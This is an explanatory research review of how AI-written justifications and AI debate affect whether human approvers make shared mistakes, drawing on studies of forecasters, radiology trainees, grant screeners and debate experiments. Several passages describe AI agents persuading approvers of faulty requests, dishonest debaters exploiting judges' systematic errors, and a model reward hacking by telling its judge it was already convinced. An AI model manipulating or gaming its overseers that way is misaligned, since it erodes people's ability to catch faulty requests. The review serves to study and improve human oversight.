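A shared justification is dangerous only if the people who read it tend to make the same mistakes. Evidence from real people is mixed. Forecasters who shared information made more of the same mistakes, hospital trainees who used the same AI made fewer, and a study of an online forecasting community found no clear effect. The findings conflict much less when the cases where the AI was wrong are counted separately.

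### Mistakes people share without a common adviser

Hard cases make people's mistakes overlap even without an AI, and the overlap can be large. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reanalysed three large sets of human judgments: labels for 10,000 images, ratings of the emotion portrayed in 7,442 video clips, and forecasts on 497 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as three equally accurate people would be if their mistakes were independent. For the clips and the forecasts, it was 2.7 times as often.

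Choosing more accurate forecasters helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with an expected 0.15% for independent errors.

The cases that an AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined cases where a person and an AI disagreed and a second person, judging independently, broke the tie. When the AI was wrong, these tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, so more than half the time they made the AI's mistake without its influence. People who had reached a different answer before they saw the AI's advice rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but they rarely changed their minds, so they also lost much of the benefit of good advice.

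If three approvers who use the same AI accept the same false claim, the AI may not be the cause. Measuring its effect requires comparing them with people who judge the same cases without it.

### Forecasters on the same team

The Good Judgment Project allows one such comparison, though with human teammates in place of an AI. Some forecasters received the same randomly assigned training, and some belonged to teams whose members could see one another's forecasts. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated how often forecasters should be wrong together, given question difficulty and each person's accuracy, then checked whether they were wrong together more often than that.

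In a comparison of 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams, two forecasters on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.20), and three were wrong together 1.21 times as often. Forecasters who shared only their training showed no such increase.

That effect is modest. If two forecasters on different teams were both wrong on 10% of questions, two similar teammates would both be wrong on 11.5%. It is unclear how much of the increase came from seeing the forecasts, because team membership may not have been random and people with similar views or sources may have ended up together.

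A single AI-written justification could have a larger effect than this. Teammates see several forecasts, which may disagree, and each can add new information. Three approvers who read only the agent's page have neither safeguard. The training result is more reassuring because it suggests that an organisation can teach all its approvers the same method without making them miss the same requests.

### Trainees who diagnosed cancer with the same AI

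*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that using the same AI can make people's errors more diverse. The paper reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. In the first, 336 medical trainees new to radiology attended a lecture and a short workshop, then judged whether each of 30 lung scans showed cancer, which half of them did.

The trainees were randomly divided into four groups of 84. One group had AI help during the workshop, one while judging the scans, one during both, and one not at all. The AI outlined the suspicious spot in green, gave a probability of cancer, and listed seven measured or descriptive features, such as the spot's volume and location. It gave no written rationale. Trainees with AI help knew that the AI could be wrong, and it was wrong on 5 of the 30 scans.

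To measure shared mistakes, He and colleagues used a *common-error index*. For every scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many others in the same group also got it wrong, then averaged the counts. A trainee with two errors, one shared with five others and one with six, would score 5.5. The average score was 47.1 in the group without AI and 25.7 in the group that had AI only while judging. Since each trainee had 83 others in the group, a typical mistake was shared with 57% of them in the first group and 31% in the second.

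Part of this drop occurs because a more accurate group has fewer errors to share. If errors were independent, the index would be about 83 times the error rate, or 26.7 without AI and 20.3 with it. Better accuracy therefore explains only about 6 points of the 21-point drop. Converted to the error correlation used for approvers, the figures imply a fall from roughly 0.36 to 0.09.

The researchers also simulated committees by forming every possible group of three trainees and taking a majority vote. They compared each committee's accuracy with an *independence benchmark*, the accuracy it would have if its members' errors were independent. For three members who are each right with probability p, the benchmark is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that at least two are right. Trainees without AI were right 67.8% of the time, which gives a benchmark of 75.6%. Their committees were right only 70.5% of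 the time, so shared errors lowered their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Independence benchmark | Gap (points) | Cancers the committee missed | Healthy scans it called cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 | 23.0% | 30.3% |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 | 21.6% | 13.2% |
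| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 | 9.1% | 13.2% |

Voting added 7.1 points to accuracy when trainees had AI while judging, compared with 2.7 points when they had none. The published figures imply that all three members of a committee were wrong on roughly one scan in eight without AI, but only one in forty with AI while judging.

The most likely explanation is that the AI corrected a mistake many trainees were already making. Without the AI, they often mistook harmless spots for cancer, and committees did so on 41.5% of healthy scans. The AI was usually right about those scans, so the remaining errors were more scattered.

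AI help in the workshop alone made individuals more accurate but widened the gap to the benchmark, perhaps because everyone learned to approach the scans in the same way. This seems to conflict with the forecasters' result for shared training, but that training did not consist of examples marked up by a single AI.

In the second experiment, one group used the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked without it. On the remaining scans, the group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI help, and its gap to the benchmark was half as large. Using the AI can therefore have benefits that last after it is removed, at least for beginners and within a single session.

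In the table, committees whose members had AI only while judging missed more cancers than committees without AI (21.6% versus 17.5%). This matters for approvals because a missed cancer is the closest counterpart to a faulty request that gets approved. Overall accuracy still rose because false alarms fell by much more than misses rose.

### A weak test of influence on forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for AI influence outside the laboratory, using Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 568 of the site's questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Switching between these models would therefore have done little to diversify a forecaster's advice.

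But that figure can't be compared with the approvers' error correlation, because Spiro defined an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction, so even forecasters who guessed independently would have strongly correlated errors.

To see whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and the models' answers tended to lie in that direction. After Spiro adjusted for this, the community moved only an estimated 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between its old forecast and the models' answer. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models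 to 0.7 points towards them.

This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The second forecast came from early 2023, before the three models existed, so forecasters could have consulted only earlier models. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the site takes the median of their forecasts, which would barely change if a few people copied an AI.

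Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were overconfident. The two patterns were already very similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, perhaps because the models had learned human biases from their training data. The comparison covered only five topics, so the similarity could be due to chance. If it is real, some of an AI's mistakes will be ones its readers were already inclined to make, and those readers will find them hard to notice.

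### Separating the cases where the AI was wrong

These results can all be true at once, because an AI can reduce shared errors on most cases and increase them on the few it gets wrong. An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Three approvers consider 1,000 faulty requests, and a separate AI advises them on each one:

- On 900 requests, the AI correctly recommends refusal. Of these, 300 are hard, and an approver without AI would miss 70% of them. The same approver would miss 5% of the other 600. With the AI's advice, each approver misses 5% of all 900.
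- On 100 requests, the AI wrongly recommends approval. An approver without AI would miss 20% of these, but with the AI's advice each approver misses 50%.

If approvers err independently within each kind of request, the results are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of each approver | 26% | 9.5% |
| Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Requests missed by all three | 104 | 13 |
| – of the 900 where the AI is right | 103 | 0.1 |
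| – of the 100 where the AI is wrong | 0.8 | 12.5 |

On the requests where the AI is wrong, all three approvers now miss about 16 times as many as before. An auditor who saw only the first three rows would conclude that the AI had made the approvers more accurate and more independent.

The last row is the relevant one when an agent writes the justification for its own request, because the agent recommends approving every faulty request. The large gains in the other rows came from an adviser that recommended refusal. Evidence that AI advice makes people's errors more diverse on average is therefore of little use for judging the effect of a shared justification.

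In the cancer study, trainees who had AI only while judging were wrong on 22.8% of scans when the AI was right and 33.3% when it was wrong. They overruled two thirds of its wrong answers, whereas the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment seldom overruled a wrong suggestion. The trainees' resistance probably helps explain why their errors did not cluster more. But He and colleagues separated results by whether the AI was right only for groups that had it while judging, so it is unclear whether trainees without it would have done better on the five scans it got wrong.

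Other medical studies often report how much readers agree, which is hard to interpret without the same split. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI help raised agreement between readers from 26% to 72% and made them considerably more accurate. But when the AI missed an abnormal finding, readers followed it 70% of the time. At that rate, three readers would all follow it in at least 34% of such cases, even if nothing else linked their decisions. Some readers would have missed the finding anyway, as the tiebreakers in *Beyond AI advice* did.

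More agreement doesn't always mean more deference. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found that AI help raised agreement between radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 86 cases, at least five of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76. This is good evidence that experts can overrule an AI as a group, but the count leaves out any cases where most of them accepted its mistakes.

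Unchanged agreement can mean that people ignored the AI. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, agreement among six radiologists was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. Each radiologist's ratings were almost identical in both conditions, so the AI could have had little effect on how similar their errors were.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* that AI advice made people's choices more accurate but also more alike, and that each person contributed less knowledge that the AI lacked. That knowledge is the main reason to consult people when the AI is wrong. In their tests, personalising the advice worked well for individuals and groups.

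### Many readers of one AI-written rationale

A field experiment on grant applications comes closer to an approval process, because many people read the same AI-written case. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports how 228 people screened 48 proposals for the next round of a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation and a rationale of about 200 words on each criterion. About 21 people judged each proposal in each condition. Everyone could read the full application, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes.

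| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners who agreed, without seeing it | Agreed after seeing the recommendation | Agreed after also seeing the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal independently, and they meet only if they disagree. The percentages in the table imply that two screeners would both agree with a "fail" recommendation at least 14% of the time without seeing it, 36% after seeing it, and 42% after also reading the rationale. The true figures would be higher if screeners found some recommendations more convincing than others. If both agree with a wrong recommendation, they skip the discussion that might have corrected it.

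The recommendation itself had most of the effect, and the rationale added only about 5 points. The rationale made no difference on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. On matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when they saw its rationale. This held for both experts and non-experts. In an agent's justification, the comparable statement would be that a change is routine and low-risk.

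When GPT-4 recommended a pass, the rationale had no additional effect. This is only somewhat reassuring for approval processes, because 78% of screeners already agreed with those recommendations without seeing them, which left fewer people for a rationale to persuade. An approver who would refuse by default might be easier to persuade.

The same researchers analysed all 3,002 decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). Screeners made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without AI, but they did no better with rationales than with the recommendation alone. They agreed with the AI more often when its rationales were more persuasive or were consistent across criteria. There were also signs that rationales led screeners to reject promising but unconventional proposals, the kind of error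 several people using the same AI could make together.

None of these studies reports how often several people accept the same AI-written rationale when it is wrong, compared with people who judge the same cases without it. Lane and colleagues come closest, but their main analysis treats each decision separately, and many of the judgments had no objectively correct answer. The cancer study has correct answers and simulated committees but no written argument. Peer review, code review and legal work also involve several people judging one document, and research in those fields may include relevant evidence.

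Researchers could calculate part of the missing figure from existing experiments. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, first without AI and later with AI results that were deliberately wrong on 12 of them. Six radiologists form 20 groups of three, so researchers could count how often all three members of a group were wrong on those 12 X-rays with and without the false result. The estimate would be rough because all 240 combinations of group and X-ray come from the same 12 images, and one or two unusually misleading images could change it considerably.

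## Adding the case against

An organisation can keep the AI's argument and put an argument for refusal beside it. Courts have long asked juries to decide between opposing advocates, and researchers have tried the same arrangement with AI advisers. Most of these researchers were studying how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their work is relevant to approvals because they compared the two-sided format with a one-sided format that closely resembles an AI-written justification.

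### Consultancy and debate

In *consultancy*, the one-sided format, a single adviser argues for one answer to a judge, who then decides. The researchers usually assign the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used these steps:

1. The judge reads a claim, calls it true or false, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
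2. The consultant argues for its assigned answer, and the judge asks questions.
3. The consultant replies, then presents its final evidence.
4. The judge decides again and gives a new confidence.

In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers over several rounds. Each can attack the other's claims, and in this version the judge could question either one. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If the agent in the payment-system example writes that the matching program owns the account, an opponent can answer by citing one entry from the personnel file.

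An approver who sees only an AI-written justification is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, where a single consultant argues for an answer that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison for anyone who has to accept or reject a single model's answer. They add that in early experiments with human consultants, many judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Approvers have an advantage over those judges because most requests are sound, so the agent is usually arguing for the right answer. But the agent always argues for approval, so it argues for the wrong answer whenever a request is faulty.

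### Debates about a hidden text

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way of supervising AI. The best-known early successes used reading-comprehension questions about a story that only the debaters could see. In this setup, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with language models as debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, while making the consultant more persuasive reduced it.

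The results were weaker without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an answer.

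Approvers are somewhere between these conditions. They can open the logs, but an approver with two minutes to read ten thousand lines is not much better off than a judge who cannot see the story. A debate could help that approver by pointing out the decisive line. It would add little if the advisers were arguing about who owns the account and the screen already showed the owner.

### How people judged after each format

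Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge 121 factual claims about it. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o and could cite reference sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, over 448 sessions of each.

The consultancy average combines two very different situations. The published breakdown implies that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, but in only 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood. Of the judges who started out right and faced a wrong consultant, 49.3% stayed right. For approvals, this corresponds to a lone advocate getting a faulty request approved about 63% of the time, whereas judges were wrong 30% of the time after debate.

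Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The mainstream group was the one whose accuracy fell under consultancy, so holding the better-supported general view did not protect people from a wrong argument about a particular claim.

The advisers in that study had sources to cite, but those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had no privileged material. The paper, accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion, and said how confident they were. They then read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. The debaters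 were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. Participants could not look anything up.

The main debate result comes from the 92 people who judged alone and answered a question about the debate's own subject:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
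| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Each format led about one person in five to correct a wrong answer, but consultancy led far more people to give up a right answer. It also left people considerably more confident without making them more accurate. Three approvers who have all read a persuasive justification may therefore feel sure of their votes, but their confidence is weak evidence that the request is sound.

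The samples are small. By a rough calculation from the counts, the two changes in accuracy differ by 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 36. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left more room for improvement. Chance could explain the gap between the two final accuracy rates.

An accuracy of 57.6% is also not high. Carro and colleagues made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised this group's accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

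### When the AI is usually right

Consultancy looks especially bad in these experiments because the consultant was wrong so often. Suppose, based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, that judges are right 84% of the time with a truthful consultant, 37% with a wrong one, and 70% after any debate. Consultancy then gives better overall accuracy than debate whenever the AI is right on more than about 70% of questions.

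Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people with an AI just above that level. Their first study gave 192 participants four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could chat freely with an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

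Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments, and neither group beat the model's 75%. But those who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fits the pattern in the other experiments, where the opposing argument mattered most when the first adviser was wrong.

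An organisation that judged debate by overall accuracy could easily reject it for the wrong reason. Take 10,000 requests, 500 of them faulty, and a single approver who performs like Rahman and colleagues' judges. With a debate, that approver would approve about 160 fewer faulty requests than with a lone justification, but would also refuse about 1,300 more sound ones. This is worthwhile if approving a faulty request is more than about eight times as harmful as refusing a sound one. (The estimate assumes that approvers would not trust an agent more for being right 95% of the time. If they did, the lone justification would let through even more faulty requests.)

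### Research after reading the answer

The second study by Recchia and colleagues is less encouraging about whether approvers can correct a one-sided case by themselves. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

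Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion look better supported. The security officer makes this mistake when they open the logs, see that the matching program really did fail, and close the window.

Half the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert. Ten people who worked without any AI help were also right 73% of the time, though a group that small allows only a rough comparison.

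Asking the agent to suggest how approvers might check its request is therefore a poor substitute for giving them an argument against the request. Approvers who have only a list of checks must still find the objection themselves.

### Human groups: voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also examined groups of human judges and found that independent voting did better than discussion. To test voting, they took people who had read the same debate and answered without seeing anyone else's answers, then sorted them into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes produced the best result in the study, an increase from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

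Much of that gain came from reading the debate, which made the people in these groups 13.0 percentage points more accurate as individuals, compared with 19.4 points for their majority votes. The rest came from majority voting, which lowers accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time. Here, individual accuracy rose from just below half to just above it. The published results also do not include how often all three members were wrong, which is the figure that matters when every approver must consent.

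Participants talked in separate groups of two to four in an online chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 52.0% at the start, 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. During the discussion, 4.7% of participants changed from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from 63 to 68.

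In another experiment, each participant discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A meeting of approvers might do better because colleagues from different departments know different things, whereas these participants had all read the same text and knew little else about the subject. But if approvers have nothing new to tell one another, talking seems mostly to make them more confident.

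### Panels of AI judges

The same paper's results for AI judges are not a good substitute for its human results. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% after it, a drop that chance could explain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. These models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

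Carro and colleagues instructed each AI judge on the panels to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop occurred in panels where most judges had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

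The AI judges tended to switch to the majority's answer. In three-judge panels of identical models that did not have to reach a consensus, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the models and personas changed together, it is unclear which helped.

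### Errors that every judge shares

A debater that knows how its judges go wrong can exploit their errors. Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss this problem, known as *judge hacking*, in a 2026 paper on debate. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that systematic errors, which a judge makes predictably in the same kind of case, could let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Adding judges does not correct systematic errors, just as it does not correct for misleading evidence in the jury model.

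The AI panels behaved as this argument predicts. When most members shared a false belief, a majority vote preserved the error, and enlarging the panel did not help. Nobody appears to have tested this with people by having juries with similar backgrounds and juries with mixed backgrounds judge the same debates.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such errors a weak point of debate and offers only a partial remedy. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The five also include limited attention and limited expertise, which people with long approval queues also face.

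For an organisation, a diverse jury means approvers who would be fooled by different things. Three engineers trained by the same manager may all become less careful when they see a log entry with a timestamp. A finance manager may ignore the timestamp but accept a claim of urgency too readily. If an engineer and the finance manager must both approve, a misleading text has to fool each of them in a different way.

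Carro and colleagues assigned the statements their debaters argued for, so their experiments show how debate performs on typical questions. Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial, meaning the claims on which judges are easiest to mislead. An agent that learns which requests get approved may increasingly rely on such claims, and average accuracy would then overstate how well judges perform.

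### Two sides of one shared text

In a debate, the opposing case gives every approver a chance to see any false claim it exposes. But because all the approvers read the same two arguments, they all miss any fact that both sides leave out.

In the payment-system example, an opponent that has read only the agent's page might argue that the matching program needs a smaller permission, or that the change can wait until Monday. These are real objections, and the agent can answer them, but neither side mentions the contractor. After following an apparently thorough argument about the program's permissions, the approvers might take the opponent's silence about the owner as a sign that nobody disputes the owner.

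The experiments could not reveal this failure, because the researchers always gave one debater the true statement to defend. When a request is faulty, the opponent also defends the right conclusion, which is refusal. But it may not find the reason to refuse, and a weak case could make the justification look stronger than it did alone.

Giving all three approvers the same opposing case limits its benefit, because it alerts all of them or none. Suppose the case exposes a misleading claim half the time, and approvers then do as well as on any other faulty request. This has the same effect as halving the share of misleading justifications, which in the earlier example lowered the joint miss rate from 7.5% to 3.8%. Separate evidence that helped each approver about as much lowered it to 1.4%.

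Automating AI safety work presents a similar difficulty. *automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail there because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Two arguments built on the same false support ticket are an extreme example, and further rounds of debate would only produce more text based on that ticket.

### Who should write the opposing case

The easiest option is to ask the agent to argue against its own request. This takes almost no extra work, and in Recchia and colleagues' first study a single model wrote the arguments for both answers. But an agent that has confused two accounts will usually repeat the mistake in both the justification and the objection, and an agent whose goal is approval can deliberately write a weak objection.

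A second copy of the same model is only slightly better, because it would have no stake in the request but would probably share many of the first copy's blind spots. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both got good results using identical models on the two sides, but the researchers had told each side which answer to defend. In an approval process, the opponent has to be able to find the fault without being told.

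Elasky and colleagues studied what makes such a critic useful, using AI judges and answers to programming and logic problems. Their critic read another model's answer and could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, where the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims.

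In the other two pairings, the judge checked much less once it had the critic's text, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. People might do the same if each approver assumes that the critic has already examined the record. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an organisation can test both conditions before it adopts a critic. It can give past requests with known outcomes to the critic and to its approvers separately, then see which finds more faults and whether approvers open the records the critic cites.

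The critic should also be free to agree with a request. If 5% of requests are faulty and the critic must always argue for refusal, 19 of every 20 of its arguments will be against a sound request. Approvers may learn to skip these arguments, or a fluent critic may persuade them to refuse useful work by making many claims. Letting the critic report no objection avoids most of this. But approvers will all read the same agreement, which can wrongly reassure all of them, so the screen should show which records the critic examined and which it could not reach.

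One critique may be enough. Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models on mathematics problems with an AI judge, found that another round helped more when the judge was weaker. Neither study used human judges, so an organisation might start with a single critique and allow the agent a reply only on difficult requests. That would also limit how much approvers have to read.

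The critic's incentives need as much care as the agent's. In the same study, a model trained alone on the judge's rewards learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced. Google DeepMind's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training two models against each other can reduce such exploitation. But a critic rewarded for every refusal would learn to obtain refusals whether or not the requests were faulty. It would be safer to reward it for faults that an investigation later confirms.

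The best opponent is therefore a different model, or a person when the stakes are high enough. It should start with the proposed command and the primary record, and write down its concerns before reading the justification. It also needs at least one source that the agent did not use. Suppose the agent relies on a support ticket to justify giving a contractor access to the payment system. An opponent who reads the same ticket will probably believe it too, even if its judgment is independent. A personnel file showing that the contractor left in the spring would give the opponent a reason to question the request.

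## Giving each approver separate evidence

The opponent in the payment-system example could question the request because it had a personnel file that the agent had not used. Approvers can have their own sources too. An organisation can withhold the justification, give different records to different approvers, or commission several summaries. Each of these makes it harder for one misleading text to fool everyone. But a good justification also helps people find faults, so each approver who works without one will probably miss more faulty requests.

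### How much individual accuracy is worth giving up

In the earlier example, three approvers who share a justification each miss 20% of faulty requests, and 7.5% get past all three, mostly because the same misleading pages fool all of them. Suppose separate evidence raises each approver's miss rate to 25% but makes the misses independent. Then 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of faulty requests get past all three. That is about a fifth as many as before, even though each approver misses more.

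The two arrangements perform equally well when the individual miss rate is about 42%, because the cube of that rate is about 7.5%. Approvers with separate evidence could therefore each miss twice as many faulty requests as before and still do slightly better as a group.

This calculation overstates the benefit of separate evidence. It assumes that misses become fully independent, but some requests are hard whatever the approver reads. If each approver misses 90% of the hardest tenth of faulty requests and 17.8% of the rest, the individual miss rate is still 25%, but the joint miss rate is 7.8%, which eliminates the advantage. The calculation also assumes that each approver's evidence can reveal the fault, which depends on how the organisation divides the evidence.

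It leaves out sound requests. Suppose that approvers with separate evidence each refuse 10% of sound requests instead of 5%, again independently. Among 10,000 requests, 500 of them faulty, giving approvers separate evidence would stop about 30 more faulty requests and block about 1,220 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if approving a faulty request is more than about 40 times as harmful as refusing a sound one. Refusing a sound request does less harm if it leads to a closer look instead of ending the matter.

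### Recording a verdict before reading the justification

The smallest change to the approval screen is to hide the agent's page until the approver has examined the proposed command and the primary record and entered a provisional yes or no. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for accountants, who would have to enter a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their level of confidence before the screen showed any AI output.

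*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early experiment on this idea with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without thinking.

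| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48% without reducing overall accuracy. These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they are only indirect evidence about deciding first. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw its suggestions still did far better than people who used forcing functions. People who decided first had also answered before seeing a suggestion, so if that design worked about as well as the average forcing function, many of them must have chosen the right ingredient and then abandoned it after seeing the AI's suggestion.

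Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had already found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from such interventions. Near the end of a long queue, even an approver who enjoys it may act like someone who doesn't.

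The benefit depends heavily on how often approvers change their decisions after reading the justification. In *Beyond AI advice*, people who had first reached the right answer gave it up for wrong advice about 20% of the time. Suppose approvers miss 25% of faulty requests when they read only the record, then reverse a fifth of their correct refusals after reading the justification. Their final miss rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40%, barely under the break-even point of 42%. Approvers would probably also tend to reverse their refusals on the same requests, because they read the same justification, and even a slight tendency to do so would remove the remaining advantage.

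A provisional verdict should therefore constrain the final decision to some extent. An organisation could let a refusal stand unless the approver answers the original objection by citing an entry in the primary record, rather than the agent's explanation.

Approvers who reach a verdict from the record before reading the AI's justification may cling to that verdict when it is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* treats this as an open question, and the data in *Beyond AI advice* give the concern some support, because people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time. In an approval process, the harm is mainly that sound requests get rejected, because an approver who wrongly says no may not change their mind after reading a correct justification. An approver who wrongly says yes will then read a page recommending yes, which was unlikely to correct the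 mistake anyway.

### Blind checking in forensic science and mammography

Forensic laboratories have a procedure similar to verdict-first review, called *sequential unmasking*. An examiner describes the trace from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's sample, and receives other information about the case only in stages. This stops the examiner from seeing features in a smudged print only because the suspect's print led them to expect those features.

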